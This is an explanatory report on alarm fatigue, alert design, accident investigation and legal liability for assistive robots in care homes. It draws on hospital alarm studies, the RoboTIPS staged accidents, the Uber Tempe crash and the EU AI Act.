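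Most research on alarm fatigue concerns hospital monitors, which sound much more often than a care robot should. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days from 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco. Many appeared only as text, but staff heard 187 per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that warned of abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% false.

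The hospital's settings caused some of the noise. The manufacturer had supplied the alarm for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, as a silent message. The hospital had set it to beep, and patients who had the condition all the time set it off repeatedly. Drew and colleagues recommend sounding it only when the irregular rhythm starts or stops.

An alarm can also be accurate but useless. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at an American children's hospital for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded (*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*). In intensive care, about 76% of the alarms about a patient's condition were correct, but only 13% required action. On the general ward, 39% were correct and 1% required action. A more accurate sensor would not have removed the correct but unnecessary alarms. In a care home,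 a monitor might correctly report that a resident is on the floor when she is doing her physiotherapy exercises and doesn't need help.

The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. In intensive care, the median response time was 1.6 minutes when the patient's equipment had produced fewer than 30 unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours, and 16 minutes when it had produced 80 or more. On the ward, the medians showed no steady pattern, but the slowest quarter of responses took more than 57 minutes after 80 or more unnecessary alarms, compared with more than about 18 minutes after fewer than 30.

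These figures are consistent with alarm fatigue but don't prove it. Bonafide and colleagues studied too few nurses to adjust for workload or how ill each child was. A nurse who had just checked a wriggling baby three times may also have had good reason to think the fourth alarm came from a loose sensor.

A later study of 100 children and 38 nurses at the same hospital supports that second explanation. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports an average response time of seven minutes overall but under one minute for alarms that needed action. The nurses seem to have been good at predicting which alarms mattered. They responded faster when the child had no family at the bedside, and a little more slowly with each hour of the shift.

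In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments and found very little sign of fatigue among staff. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm, and this time rose by only one second for every additional 128 alarms an hour. However, staff can confirm an alarm without helping the patient, so confirmation time is a weaker measure than the arrival times in the video study.

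Other hospital staff respond much less reliably. In the intensive care study *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before the hospital introduced a manual and to 46.9% afterwards. The ineffective responses included ignoring alarms and turning them off without looking for the cause. The 60% response rate in the care home example is therefore not especially pessimistic.

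Drew and colleagues also describe a 2010 death at a prestigious American medical centre. Several low-heart-rate alarms had sounded before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

A care home monitor would produce a tiny fraction of the alarms in these studies. The home in the example gets one false alert per resident every two days, so its staff may not be exhausted by constant noise but may still learn that the alerts are nearly always wrong. None of the hospital studies separates these two effects.

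### Do bed alarms and fall detectors protect people?

Bed alarms, which sound when a patient's weight leaves the mattress, have been tested better than most alerts. A randomised trial led by Ronald Shorr compared 16 nursing units in an American hospital over 18 months, with 27,672 patients. Half the units received training and technical support to encourage staff to use bed alarms, while the others had alarms available but no encouragement. Use was almost 36 times higher in the first group, according to HFM Magazine's *360 bed alarms fail to reduce patient falls*, but falls and injuries did not decrease. The estimated risk of falling was 9% higher in the units with encouragement, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% lower to 53% higher.

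Shorr blamed false alarms that led nurses to ignore the warnings. He also pointed out that the patient may already be on the floor when the alarm sounds, which a better staff response could not fix.

The trial is weaker evidence against the alarms themselves than it first appears, because even the units that promoted alarms used them on only about 6% of patient-days. If the alarms had halved the risk of falling on those days, and staff had chosen patients at random, total falls would have dropped by about 3%, too little for the trial to detect. Staff presumably chose patients at high risk, so the possible benefit was larger. The trial does show that encouraging alarms across a hospital is a poor way to reduce falls.

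*Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a 2025 systematic review, also found no confirmation that detection systems reduce falls or the injuries they cause. One study it covered found a significant reduction, averaging 1.6 falls a month. But a device that detects people once they are on the floor can't prevent those falls, so its main benefit should be a shorter wait for help. That matters because 78% of older people who fall need help getting up, according to figures Malinsky and colleagues cite. A home that counts only falls could discard a detector that brings help sooner, so it should measure how long people lie on the floor.

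Laboratory results are a poor guide to how many false alerts a device will send in everyday use. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a 2026 review, describes a wearable prototype that was 100% accurate when seven people tested it with 35 simulated falls and 70 other movements, such as sitting, lying down and jumping. If the movements were independent, a device that mistook 4.2% of ordinary movements for falls would still have about a one in 20 chance of making no mistakes on those 70. Forty residents who each sat or lay down 20 times a day would make 800 such movements, and a 4.2% error rate would produce about 34 false alerts a day, compared with 20 from the noisy monitor in the example.

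Malinsky and colleagues plan to test a robot in real nursing homes, where it will patrol in the evening and at night with an infrared camera. The test is due to cover 110 residents for three months. They aim to detect at least 95% of falls and keep false alerts to no more than 10% of all alerts. If the robot reported only falls, the home in the example could have only about one false alert every five weeks and still meet the second target. The robot also reports people trying to get out of bed, and each correct report of that kind makes the second target easier to meet.

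The researchers expect the patrolling robot to visit ordinary rooms once or twice an hour, so a resident who falls just after it leaves could lie there for up to an hour without setting off an alert. A wall-mounted sensor would react sooner, but it may have blind spots that the robot can see by moving around. The published plan contains no results.

### Are false alarms worse than missed events?

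Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but causes more falls to be missed. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the two kinds of error in an experiment with 32 students. The students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials.

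One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm was never false, but it missed 32 of the 40 failures. Students took an average of 0.42 seconds to respond to a failure with the perfect alarm, 0.82 with no alarm, 0.88 with the alarm that missed failures, and 1.91 with the one that gave false alarms. The false alarms also made students less accurate at detecting failures than students with no alarm.

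Researchers distinguish between compliance, or acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, or carrying on with other work while it is silent. In this experiment false alarms reduced both, although in theory they should reduce only compliance. Students kept checking the gauge while the alarm was silent, even though their alarm never missed a problem, and their tracking suffered. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as unreliable.

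This supports cutting false alerts in care homes, but the students could see the gauge at all times, and those with the miss-prone alarm caught about 95% of the failures it missed. A carer can't look into 40 bedrooms at once, so a missed fall may do much more harm than a missed gauge reading, especially in a home that has reduced its rounds because it bought a monitor.

### Sending fewer and clearer alerts

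The easiest way to increase the share of alerts that are true may be to monitor fewer people. Suppose ten of the 40 residents account for three-quarters of the falls, and the home monitors only them. At the original threshold, false alerts drop from 140 to 35 a week and that share triples to 3.9%. The monitor would cover an average of 1.5 of the two weekly falls, so staff would have to answer about 80% of alerts, instead of 60%, to help as many people as before.

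Priority levels let staff respond quickly to a few alerts without rushing to all of them. IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, sorts alarms into high, medium and low priority according to how badly somebody could be hurt if nobody responded, and how soon. The standard also defines alarm fatigue, although *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers still disagree about how to measure it. A companion or delivery robot not sold as medical equipment may not follow any such standard, so a home should check that its low-battery tone doesn't sound like a medical emergency.

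Staff in the Swedish emergency departments took 12 times as long to confirm low-severity alarms as high-severity ones (a median of 132 seconds), but alarms at the highest severity level have to stay rare.

*Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit* reports that 18% of alarms were red, the most urgent colour, and that there were more than 27 red alarms per bed per day. A care home could keep top-level alerts rare by reserving them for a person on the floor, a robot touching somebody it shouldn't, or a fault while a robot is lifting someone. A low-battery alert could have a lower level, since it can wait for whoever maintains the robot.

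A short delay removes alerts for problems that end by themselves. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, 67% of the lower-priority oxygen alarms stopped without anyone silencing them, although some may have stopped because staff helped the baby. The safe length of delay depends on the danger. Waiting 30 seconds to see whether someone gets up from the floor does little harm compared with an hour's wait for help. For a bed alarm, even the two-second delay that some sensors use can leave staff too little time, according to *Enhancing Patient Safety Through an Integrated Internet of Things Patient Care System*. A robot moving at 1 m/s covers two metres in two seconds, so a collision warning should have no added delay.

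The mattress system in that 2024 study gave staff more time by sending separate signals when a patient sat up, moved to the edge of the bed and left it. Staff could choose which patients needed the early signals; sending them for every patient would mean many more alerts. Hospital falls decreased, but the study was not randomised.

Context can show which alerts matter. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) found that nurses used clinical and contextual details to decide how to respond. A monitor could use similar details, such as whether a carer is already in the room or whether the resident usually walks to the bathroom at that hour. *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities*, a 2025 proposal, combines a language model with fixed rules to do this. The software could wrongly dismiss a real fall, so a sensible fixed rule would be never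 to let it suppress an alert about somebody who stays on the floor.

A clear explanation helps the carer decide what to do. The nurses in the Philadelphia video study received phone messages with only a room number and the word "monitor". A carer would learn much more from "Room 12, on the floor by the bed for 40 seconds, no reply", and more still from a camera view. If staff could check each alert on a screen in 30 seconds instead of walking to the room, checking all 142 weekly alerts would take about 1.2 hours instead of 7.1. But residents would lose some privacy, and a carer might miss someone hidden behind a bed. Explanations can also make a false alert more convincing, as they made people in the simulated evacuation more likely to follow the robot.

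Hospitals have had some success with measures to manage clinical alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review of nine studies, found that these measures mostly reduced the number of alarms and the fatigue nurses reported. The studies rarely measured what happened to patients, so it is not yet proven that reducing alarms makes patients safer.

### Deciding who answers

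An alert sent to everyone can easily go unanswered because each carer assumes that another has responded. Every shift should therefore have a named first and second responder, and the alert system should use that day's rota. The home also has to update the rota when people swap shifts, go on break or leave their jobs.

Escalating unanswered alerts to a second carer protects residents when the first carer is busy. Suppose an alert escalates after two minutes, and each carer answers 60% of the alerts they receive. If their responses are independent, somebody answers 84% of alerts (1 − 0.4²). With the original sensitivity of 95%, staff would then reach about 80% of the people who fall, slightly more than with the higher threshold and one carer.

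However, the second carer would receive about 57 extra alerts a week, nearly all of them false, and would soon have the same reason to ignore them as the first. The two carers' responses would also not be independent if both were helping the same resident. With the higher threshold and a 90% response rate, only about 1.6 alerts a week would reach the second carer, so escalation works best after the home has reduced false alerts.

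The final contact for an unanswered alert should be someone outside the shift, such as an on-call manager, because a home may have only two carers at night. Escalation should stop only when somebody reports what they found. Otherwise a carer could tap "accept" in the corridor, get distracted and leave the resident on the floor with no further alert.

Some alerts may go to a remote operator who supervises robots at several sites. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, distinguish operators who watch camera feeds continuously from those who respond only to alerts. They tracked the eyes of people watching videos of two robots and found that people shifted their attention in different ways. This finding may help designers keep one robot's routine movements from distracting an operator while another does something risky, but it doesn't establish how many robots one person can safely supervise.

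Ten homes like the one in the example would send a remote operator about 1,400 alerts a week, or one every seven minutes, day and night. An operator could dismiss many of them after checking a camera, which would spare the carers a walk. But the operator can't lift anybody off the floor, so each home still needs someone on site to answer the rest.

### When an alarm is muted or fails to sound

In the ramp example, staff had muted the robot's traction warnings on earlier nights. Muting may be reasonable for an hour while someone cleans the wheels, but it is dangerous when it continues into the next shift, whose staff may take the silence to mean that nothing is wrong. A mute should expire automatically, appear on the screen and leave a record of who used it and why. If staff keep muting the same warning, the home should find out whether the warning is useless or the robot is being used somewhere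 it shouldn't be.

A device fault can also silence an alarm or trigger a false one. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) examined 70 recalls from 2001 to 2017 in the most serious US category, covering related products as well as pumps that deliver medicines and fluids. Fifteen involved alarm failures, of which ten were alarms that failed to sound and five were false alarms. Some pumps shut off during use without warning. Recalls can't show how often an individual pump fails, but they show that faulty alarms have reached patients despite regulation.

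Even a trained carer can't respond to an alarm that never sounds, such as Anoush Summers' broken wrist alarm. The robot should therefore send a regular signal to the receiver, which should sound an alert if the signal stops. The hospital monitors that Drew and colleagues studied have a similar safeguard. If interference continues for long enough, the monitors stop checking for abnormal heart rhythms, and a separate alarm alerts staff to this.

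Staff should also test the whole alert process by placing a dummy on the floor and checking that a carer comes to the door, because a test button may check only the speaker. If an undetected fault is equally likely to start at any time, it will last an average of three and a half days with weekly tests and half a day with daily ones. Testing every room with a dummy each day would take too long, but staff could test one room a day and rely on the regular signal to reveal lost connections elsewhere.

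### When nobody answers

A robot that moves can stop if nobody answers its alert. This is usually the right choice for a delivery robot on a level floor, though it may delay a medicine or block a corridor. If false alerts make the robot stop too often, staff may start pressing "resume" without looking.

For other robots, stopping can be the danger. Gao and colleagues found that some false alarms made infusion pumps stop delivering fluid, and an interrupted infusion can seriously injure or kill a patient. A lifting robot that stops halfway leaves a frail person hanging from its arms, perhaps in pain or slipping, while the only carer looks for help. The safest response depends on what the robot is doing when the alert goes unanswered. These are reasonable starting points, which the manufacturer would have to test:

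| Robot | If nobody answers | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | Stop clear of doors and fire exits, and alert the next person | A late medicine; on a slope, the robot may roll |
| Lifting robot, before the lift | Refuse to start | The resident waits, or a carer lifts by hand |
| Lifting robot, during the lift | Lower the person slowly onto a seat or bed if one is still beneath them; otherwise hold them and sound the alarm | Somebody may have moved the chair, or a limb may be trapped |
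| Exoskeleton | Keep supporting the wearer until a companion has hold of them | The battery may run out, or the wearer may faint |
| Medication dispenser | Keep the missed dose locked away and alert the next person | Missing the dose may itself be harmful |
| Fall monitor | Keep alerting people until someone reports from the room | Everyone on the list may be busy |

Most safety checks for a lift have to happen before the person leaves the bed. The robot can check that its battery has enough charge for the whole transfer, and the carer can confirm that the chair is in place and that a second person is present if the care plan requires one. Once the lift has started, an alert about a minor fault, such as a lost wireless connection, should wait until the person is sitting down. A trapped arm needs an immediate response, so the carer must have a stop button and a way to lower the person by hand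 if the power fails. Before the first resident uses the lift, the home should ask the manufacturer to demonstrate lowering by hand with a weighted dummy halfway up and the battery disconnected.

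## Investigating an accident and finding which failure caused it

When the robot in the ramp example hits a resident, the staff will probably be quick to say that the agency worker should never have sent it down the ramp. That is true, but it omits the muted warnings and the decision to put an untrained person in charge. A home that accepts this explanation may soon have the same accident with a different worker.

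### From the first minutes to the recommendations

Staff should first help the resident, keep other people away and stop the robot if it is still moving. If the robot is holding someone up, they need to support that person before cutting the power.

The home then has to preserve the evidence. It should lock the robot away without cleaning or repairing it, and disconnect it from the network so that a software update can't change it. Before switching the robot off, the home should ask the manufacturer whether doing so erases anything. Someone should photograph the ramp and the wheels at once, because a wet floor will soon dry. Staff should also save the log quickly, because recorders overwrite their oldest data. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield et al.) notes that an aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's as little as 30 seconds.

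The investigators can now build a single timeline from the robot's log, the alert system, staff phones, the rota and the care notes. They have to check the clocks against one another, because a phone that runs 90 seconds slow could make a carer appear to have answered an alert before the robot sent it. The timeline should start well before the accident, and in the ramp example no later than the first traction warning.

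Investigators should interview people separately and soon after the accident, including those who saw nothing unusual. In the fictional case of Rose, the cleaner noticed nothing odd about the robot, but when she described her weekly routine, she mentioned wiping it all over with disinfectant, which explained the damaged sensors. Interviewers should also notice when people describe the robot as if it had a mind. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues (2024), in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, report that people may describe a social robot as shy or as behaving oddly, as they would a person or an animal. If a carer says that the robot panicked, the interviewer should ask which way it moved and how fast.

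Investigators next check people's actions against the manual, the training records and any written exceptions. This produces a list of departures from the instructions, some of which may have had nothing to do with the injury.

Winfield and colleagues propose using why-because analysis to find out which failures mattered. Investigators list the relevant facts, including things that should have happened but didn't, and draw a chart linking them to the accident. They test each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. The chart of Rose's accident has two separate outcomes, her fall and the robot's failure to raise the alarm, and the robot contributed only to the failed alarm.

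Recommendations should state who will make each change and by when. Of their six recommendations, the investigators in Rose's story ranked a backup communication system for the robot first and a daily reminder for Rose to wear her alarm bracelet fifth. That order makes sense because a backup connection works even when Rose forgets something. In the ramp example, closing the ramp on the robot's map should likewise come before a memo asking staff to be careful.

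### Why safety investigators leave blame to others

In aviation, investigators may use what they collect only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims. Airlines and hospitals often have safety teams that work separately from line managers for the same reason. The carer who muted the traction warnings is more likely to admit it if they won't lose their job for doing so. If the carer keeps quiet, the home may spend weeks looking for a fault in the robot.

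The resident's family may reasonably object to a "no blame" investigation because they want to know who was responsible, and a home could use the policy to avoid accountability. The usual answer is to hold a separate inquiry into responsibility. Both inquiries can use the robot's log and the photographs, but the safety team keeps confidential what staff told it. The home can't promise staff absolute secrecy, since the law decides what a court may demand.

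A small home has no safety team, so someone from another home in the group would be a better investigator than the manager who wrote the rota. Investigations inside one organisation also tend to cover only that organisation, which is a problem when the robot, the alert system and the night worker all come from different companies. Winfield (2019), in *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, warned that after an accident like Rose's the family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong. A deployer can reduce this dependence with a lease that requires access to data and cooperation with investigations.

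The home should also investigate near misses, though more briefly. Each time the robot had earlier slipped on the ramp without hitting anyone, the home had a chance to find the problem.

### What a recorder must hold about an alert

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for a robot's data recorder. The recorder receives data from the robot but can't affect its behaviour. Each record has a date and time, and may also include the commands sent to the motors and what the motors did, sensor readings, camera stills, wireless status, anything the robot said, and a code for each decision with the reason for it. The draft gives speaking an alert as an example of a decision.

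The draft therefore covers the sending of an alert fairly well. It has no field to show whether a carer's phone received the alert or anyone answered it, although manufacturers can add their own fields. Nearly all the operating data are optional. A recorder could comply while storing little more than times and a checksum, a number calculated from the data to reveal errors. The checksum would expose accidental damage, but someone who deliberately altered a record could recalculate it, so an independent person should take a copy early.

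To trace an alert from the robot to the resident's room, an investigator needs records from several systems:

| Question | What the records must hold | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Did the robot send it? | The decision, time, wording, addressee and connection status | Robot's recorder |
| Did it arrive? | A timed receipt from each phone or screen | Alert system |
| Did anyone notice it? | Who opened or accepted it, and when | Alert system |
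| Did anyone act? | Who reached the resident, when, and what they found | Alert system and care notes |
| Had somebody muted it? | Who muted it, when and for how long, with every warning suppressed since | Robot or alert system |

With only the robot's own record, an investigator can't distinguish a carer who ignored an alert from one whose phone had a flat battery.

The recorder also has to take readings often enough. The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors about every two seconds. In the ramp example, only about 1.2 seconds pass between the robot detecting the resident and hitting them (0.3 seconds reacting and 0.9 braking). A recorder that takes a reading every two seconds has a 40% chance of taking none in that time. The recorder should therefore keep a few seconds of much faster readings in memory and save them whenever the robot brakes hard or touches something.

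### The RoboTIPS staged accidents

RoboTIPS, a research project led by Marina Jirotka at Oxford, has tested recorders and investigation methods by staging accidents. Volunteers act out a scene with a real robot, and investigators who haven't seen the script try to work out what happened.

The 2022 exercise used a version of Rose's story and a Pepper humanoid robot. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes the April pilot, in which five colleagues played the injured person, a neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the manager. Only the colleague playing the injured person knew the whole plot. Two investigators examined the scene, read the robot's data and questioned the witnesses, who were not always reliable. They correctly deduced what part the robot had played and recommended changes to how the home operated. In July the project staged the full exercise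 with an expert in accident investigation and an expert in robot safety, who also reached the correct conclusion, according to RoboTIPS (2025).

Winfield withheld the pilot's detailed findings to avoid spoiling the July exercise. The project then promised a full report, but no title in its *Publications and useful links* list clearly matches. It is therefore hard to tell which evidence led the investigators to the answer, or whether they could have found it without the recorder. Two successes are also a small sample, since a method that worked half the time would succeed twice in a row one time in four.

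The 2024 exercise is much better documented. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse where "Paul" lifts boxes in a powered exoskeleton while "Mike" supervises. The two men argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and goes home with a sore back. Paul's manager advises him to take a break, but Paul carries on without waiting for a replacement supervisor. A box then falls on his face and knocks him out.

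As part of the script, the organisers cut the power to the exoskeleton while the volunteer was not moving a box. Paul says that the exoskeleton stopped responding. His manager thinks that Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

The investigators treated the scuffle and the falling box as separate accidents. In the case of the box, they were highly confident that the exoskeleton had lost power, because all the values in the log had dropped to zero when Paul fell. They also established that Paul had ignored his manager's advice and broken the company's rules by working unsupervised.

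The investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log contained no exoskeleton arm movements during the scuffle, which suggested that he might not have. But a real, unplanned fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log. The remaining data covered only the elbows, so a shove from the shoulder might not have been recorded.

Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power loss, which seems too strong because a faulty recorder could also produce them. For that reason, participants at the debriefing recommended adding a "heartbeat", a regular record that the robot is on and working. The investigators reached the right answer, but after a real accident they would also have needed to check the battery and wiring.

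The supervisor's absence may not have made much difference either. A supervisor could hardly have caught the box when the power failed, and in the script one arrived moments later anyway. But if Paul had stopped work, as his manager advised, he would not have been under the box.

The investigators recommended a design that can't freeze under load when the power fails, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors. They also wanted co-workers to keep a minimum distance, and managers' instructions to stop work to be mandatory. The script put an exoskeleton designed for rehabilitation in a warehouse, and none of the recommendations addresses that. The paramedic could not move Paul's injured arm because the exoskeleton was stiff, and took some time to remove it, so a clinic should keep the release instructions where an ambulance crew can find them.

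A staged accident can expose weaknesses in a recorder or an investigation because the organisers know what really happened. In 2024 the investigators found the log hard to interpret, wanted a tool to plot or replay it, and had no exoskeleton expert on their team. They also thought they should have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask better questions, but they saw a danger in doing so because a log is persuasive and covers only part of what happened. Salvini and colleagues warn that investigators and judges may trust machine data more than human testimony. To address this, a colleague could study the log while the interviewer takes each witness's own account, and the two could compare notes before a second interview.

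A staged accident can't show how well the same methods would work when witnesses fear for their jobs, have had weeks to forget, or work for a manufacturer that the findings could harm. It also can't show how often untrained overseers or power failures cause accidents, because the organisers choose the cause.

### Would the resident have been hurt anyway?

In the ramp example, the investigators have found an untrained worker, muted warnings and a robot on a slope. To decide which of these caused the injury, they can use what lawyers call the but-for test. They imagine the night without one of the failures, with everything else unchanged, and ask whether the robot would still have injured the resident.

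A trained worker would probably have refused to send the robot down the ramp, but the investigators should still find out who was in charge on the earlier nights. If trained colleagues had been using the ramp all month, another trained worker might well have done the same, and the lack of training might not have mattered.

Muting the warnings helped cause the accident if answering them would have led someone to withdraw the robot. If every warning came from the ramp, anyone investigating them would have had good reason to keep the robot off it. If they came from all over the building, someone might have just fixed the wheels and left the robot in use.

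To test whether the ramp caused the collision, an investigator can compare it with the same encounter on a level floor. Showing that the robot would have been somewhere else without the ramp is not enough, because that would also be true of a perfectly safe ramp. The robot could have stopped short of a standing resident on a level floor but not on the ramp, so the slope caused the collision.

The answer changes if the resident was walking towards the robot at 0.5 m/s. The robot would then have hit them on a level floor too, while moving at about 0.57 m/s, compared with 0.80 m/s on the ramp. The slope would not have caused the collision, but it would have roughly doubled the robot's kinetic energy at impact. The investigators therefore need to know whether the resident was moving, which the resident may not remember.

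If all three failures pass the test, all three caused the injury. The test can't rank them or divide the blame, which frustrates people who want a single "real" cause. This matters less for prevention, because the home should correct all three anyway.

The test can also give the wrong answer when either of two failures would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose somebody has muted a fall alert and the carer's phone also has a flat battery. Correcting only one problem would not have brought help, so neither counts as a cause under the test, although together they left a resident on the floor. Investigators should then consider what would have happened if both had been corrected.

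Now suppose that the robot's forward sensor had stopped working before the trip and would have done so on any floor. The robot doesn't detect the resident or brake, so it would also have hit someone standing in a level corridor at full speed. The home still broke the manual's rule about ramps, but that didn't cause the collision. Responding to the muted warnings probably wouldn't have prevented it either, since they concerned the wheels.

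The role of training is less certain in this version. A trained overseer walking beside the robot on a level floor might have pressed stop in time, but only if they had seen the danger well ahead. The investigators would also have to find out why the sensor failed. If disinfectant had damaged it, as in Rose's case, the home may have caused the accident in a different way. Whatever they find, they should recommend closing the ramp, because even a robot with a working sensor can't stop there in time.

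### Blaming the nearest person

The agency worker is the easiest person to blame in every version of this accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that after accidents with automated systems, people may wrongly hold someone responsible who had little control over what the system did. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the nearest human in Elish's comparison protects the technology by absorbing the blame. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France aircraft. In an Observer column, John Naughton put the safety driver of an Uber test car in the same position.

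Elish studied high-profile accidents and how the media covered them, so her work shows that this can happen but not how often. Whether it happened in a particular case depends on how much control the person really had.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the car to watch the road and the system. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

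The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the collision was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and not doing enough to prevent automation complacency, which is the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. It attributed these failures to the company's inadequate safety culture. The board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of the company's actions and decisions, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*.

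Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family (FreightWaves, *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*).

This outcome fits Elish's argument, since the only person convicted was the one sitting in the car. The board's findings fit it less well, because they publicly set out the company's failures. Even so, the human-factors site Visual Expert objects to the board's choice of probable cause. It cites evidence that people become less vigilant and respond more slowly after even fairly short sessions of monitoring a highly automated vehicle. The board accepted this but put the operator's inattention first and the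 company's failures second.

But the operator was looking at her phone. Fading vigilance can explain why someone who is trying to watch the road reacts late, but it is a much weaker excuse for watching something else throughout the trip. She could have put the phone away without Uber's help, so it was fair to hold her partly responsible. Uber could also have expected some operators to get bored and reach for a phone, and closer oversight might have stopped her. Her inattention and the company's poor oversight can both pass the but-for test.

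Investigators can separate personal fault from a badly organised job by asking whether another competent person with the same training, information and workload would probably have done the same. Most agency workers who had never seen the manual would have sent the robot down a ramp that their colleagues had been using. A worker who had passed the course, knew that the ramp was off limits and used it to save a short walk would be at fault. In the original example, whoever muted the warnings and whoever put an untrained worker in charge are more accountable than the agency worker, even if neither was present when the robot hit the resident.

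## Deciding who is liable under present law

An investigation may find the home more accountable than its agency worker, but to be compensated for a broken hip, the resident needs a court judgment or, more often, a settlement that reflects what a court would probably decide. Investigators can leave a question open when the evidence is poor, but a judge or jury still has to decide what is more likely than not.

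### What a court has to decide

The rules differ between the EU, the UK and the United States, but a court in any of them would work through roughly the same questions:

1. Who had a duty to protect the resident? The home and the manufacturer did, and the agency that supplied the worker may have had one too.
2. Did any of them break that duty? The court compares what they did with what a reasonably careful home, manufacturer or agency would have done.
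3. Was the robot defective? The court now judges the machine, and in some claims it doesn't matter how careful the manufacturer was.
4. If somebody misused the robot, should the manufacturer have expected it?
5. Did the broken duty or the defect cause the injury? This usually means applying the but-for test.
6. If several parties are liable, how do they share the loss, and who goes short if one of them can't pay?

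Ignoring the manual is good evidence that the home was careless. But the robot may also have been unsafe, so the manufacturer can still be liable for an accident that began when someone didn't follow the instructions.

Fines are separate from compensation. A regulator can fine a care home for breaking a safety rule even if nobody is harmed, and the resident gets none of the money. A resident can win compensation even if no regulator has acted. The two overlap mainly because a court may treat a broken safety rule as evidence of carelessness.

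### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The definition covers sales materials and statements as well as the instructions. If the manual forbids ramps but the brochure shows the robot rolling down one, the manufacturer will struggle to argue that ramps were outside the intended purpose.

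Using a robot outside its intended purpose is reasonably foreseeable misuse if it may result from human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, that the provider could reasonably expect. Sending a wheeled robot down a ramp almost certainly qualifies, because many care homes have ramps and busy people take short cuts. Hanging a sling from a delivery robot to lift a resident probably doesn't qualify.

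The manufacturer would find it harder to say that it had no reason to expect the misuse if another home had complained about ramps, its own server held months of traction warnings, or the installer had walked past the ramp while mapping the building. None of these facts would excuse the home, since two parties can foresee the same danger.

### The AI Act's duties and the robots they cover

The AI Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems. Article 26 requires deployers of these systems to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system works. A deployer with reason to think that a system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A home that complied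 would have avoided all three failures in the ramp example.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard its output and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. These measures must address reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as correct use.

A deployer becomes the provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Sending a robot down a ramp is misuse but doesn't alter the system, so it probably wouldn't make the deployer a provider. A care home that reprogrammed a companion robot to diagnose breathing problems might well become the provider and have to meet the design and testing requirements itself.

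The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed much of this. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The table shows where several assistive robots probably fall, though much depends on how the manufacturer describes and sells each one.

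| Robot | Position under the amended AI Act | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exoskeleton in which AI controls movement | High-risk if an independent body must assess the device before sale | 2 August 2028 |
| Companion robot that infers emotions from faces or voices | Usually high-risk, as a listed sensitive use | 2 December 2027 |
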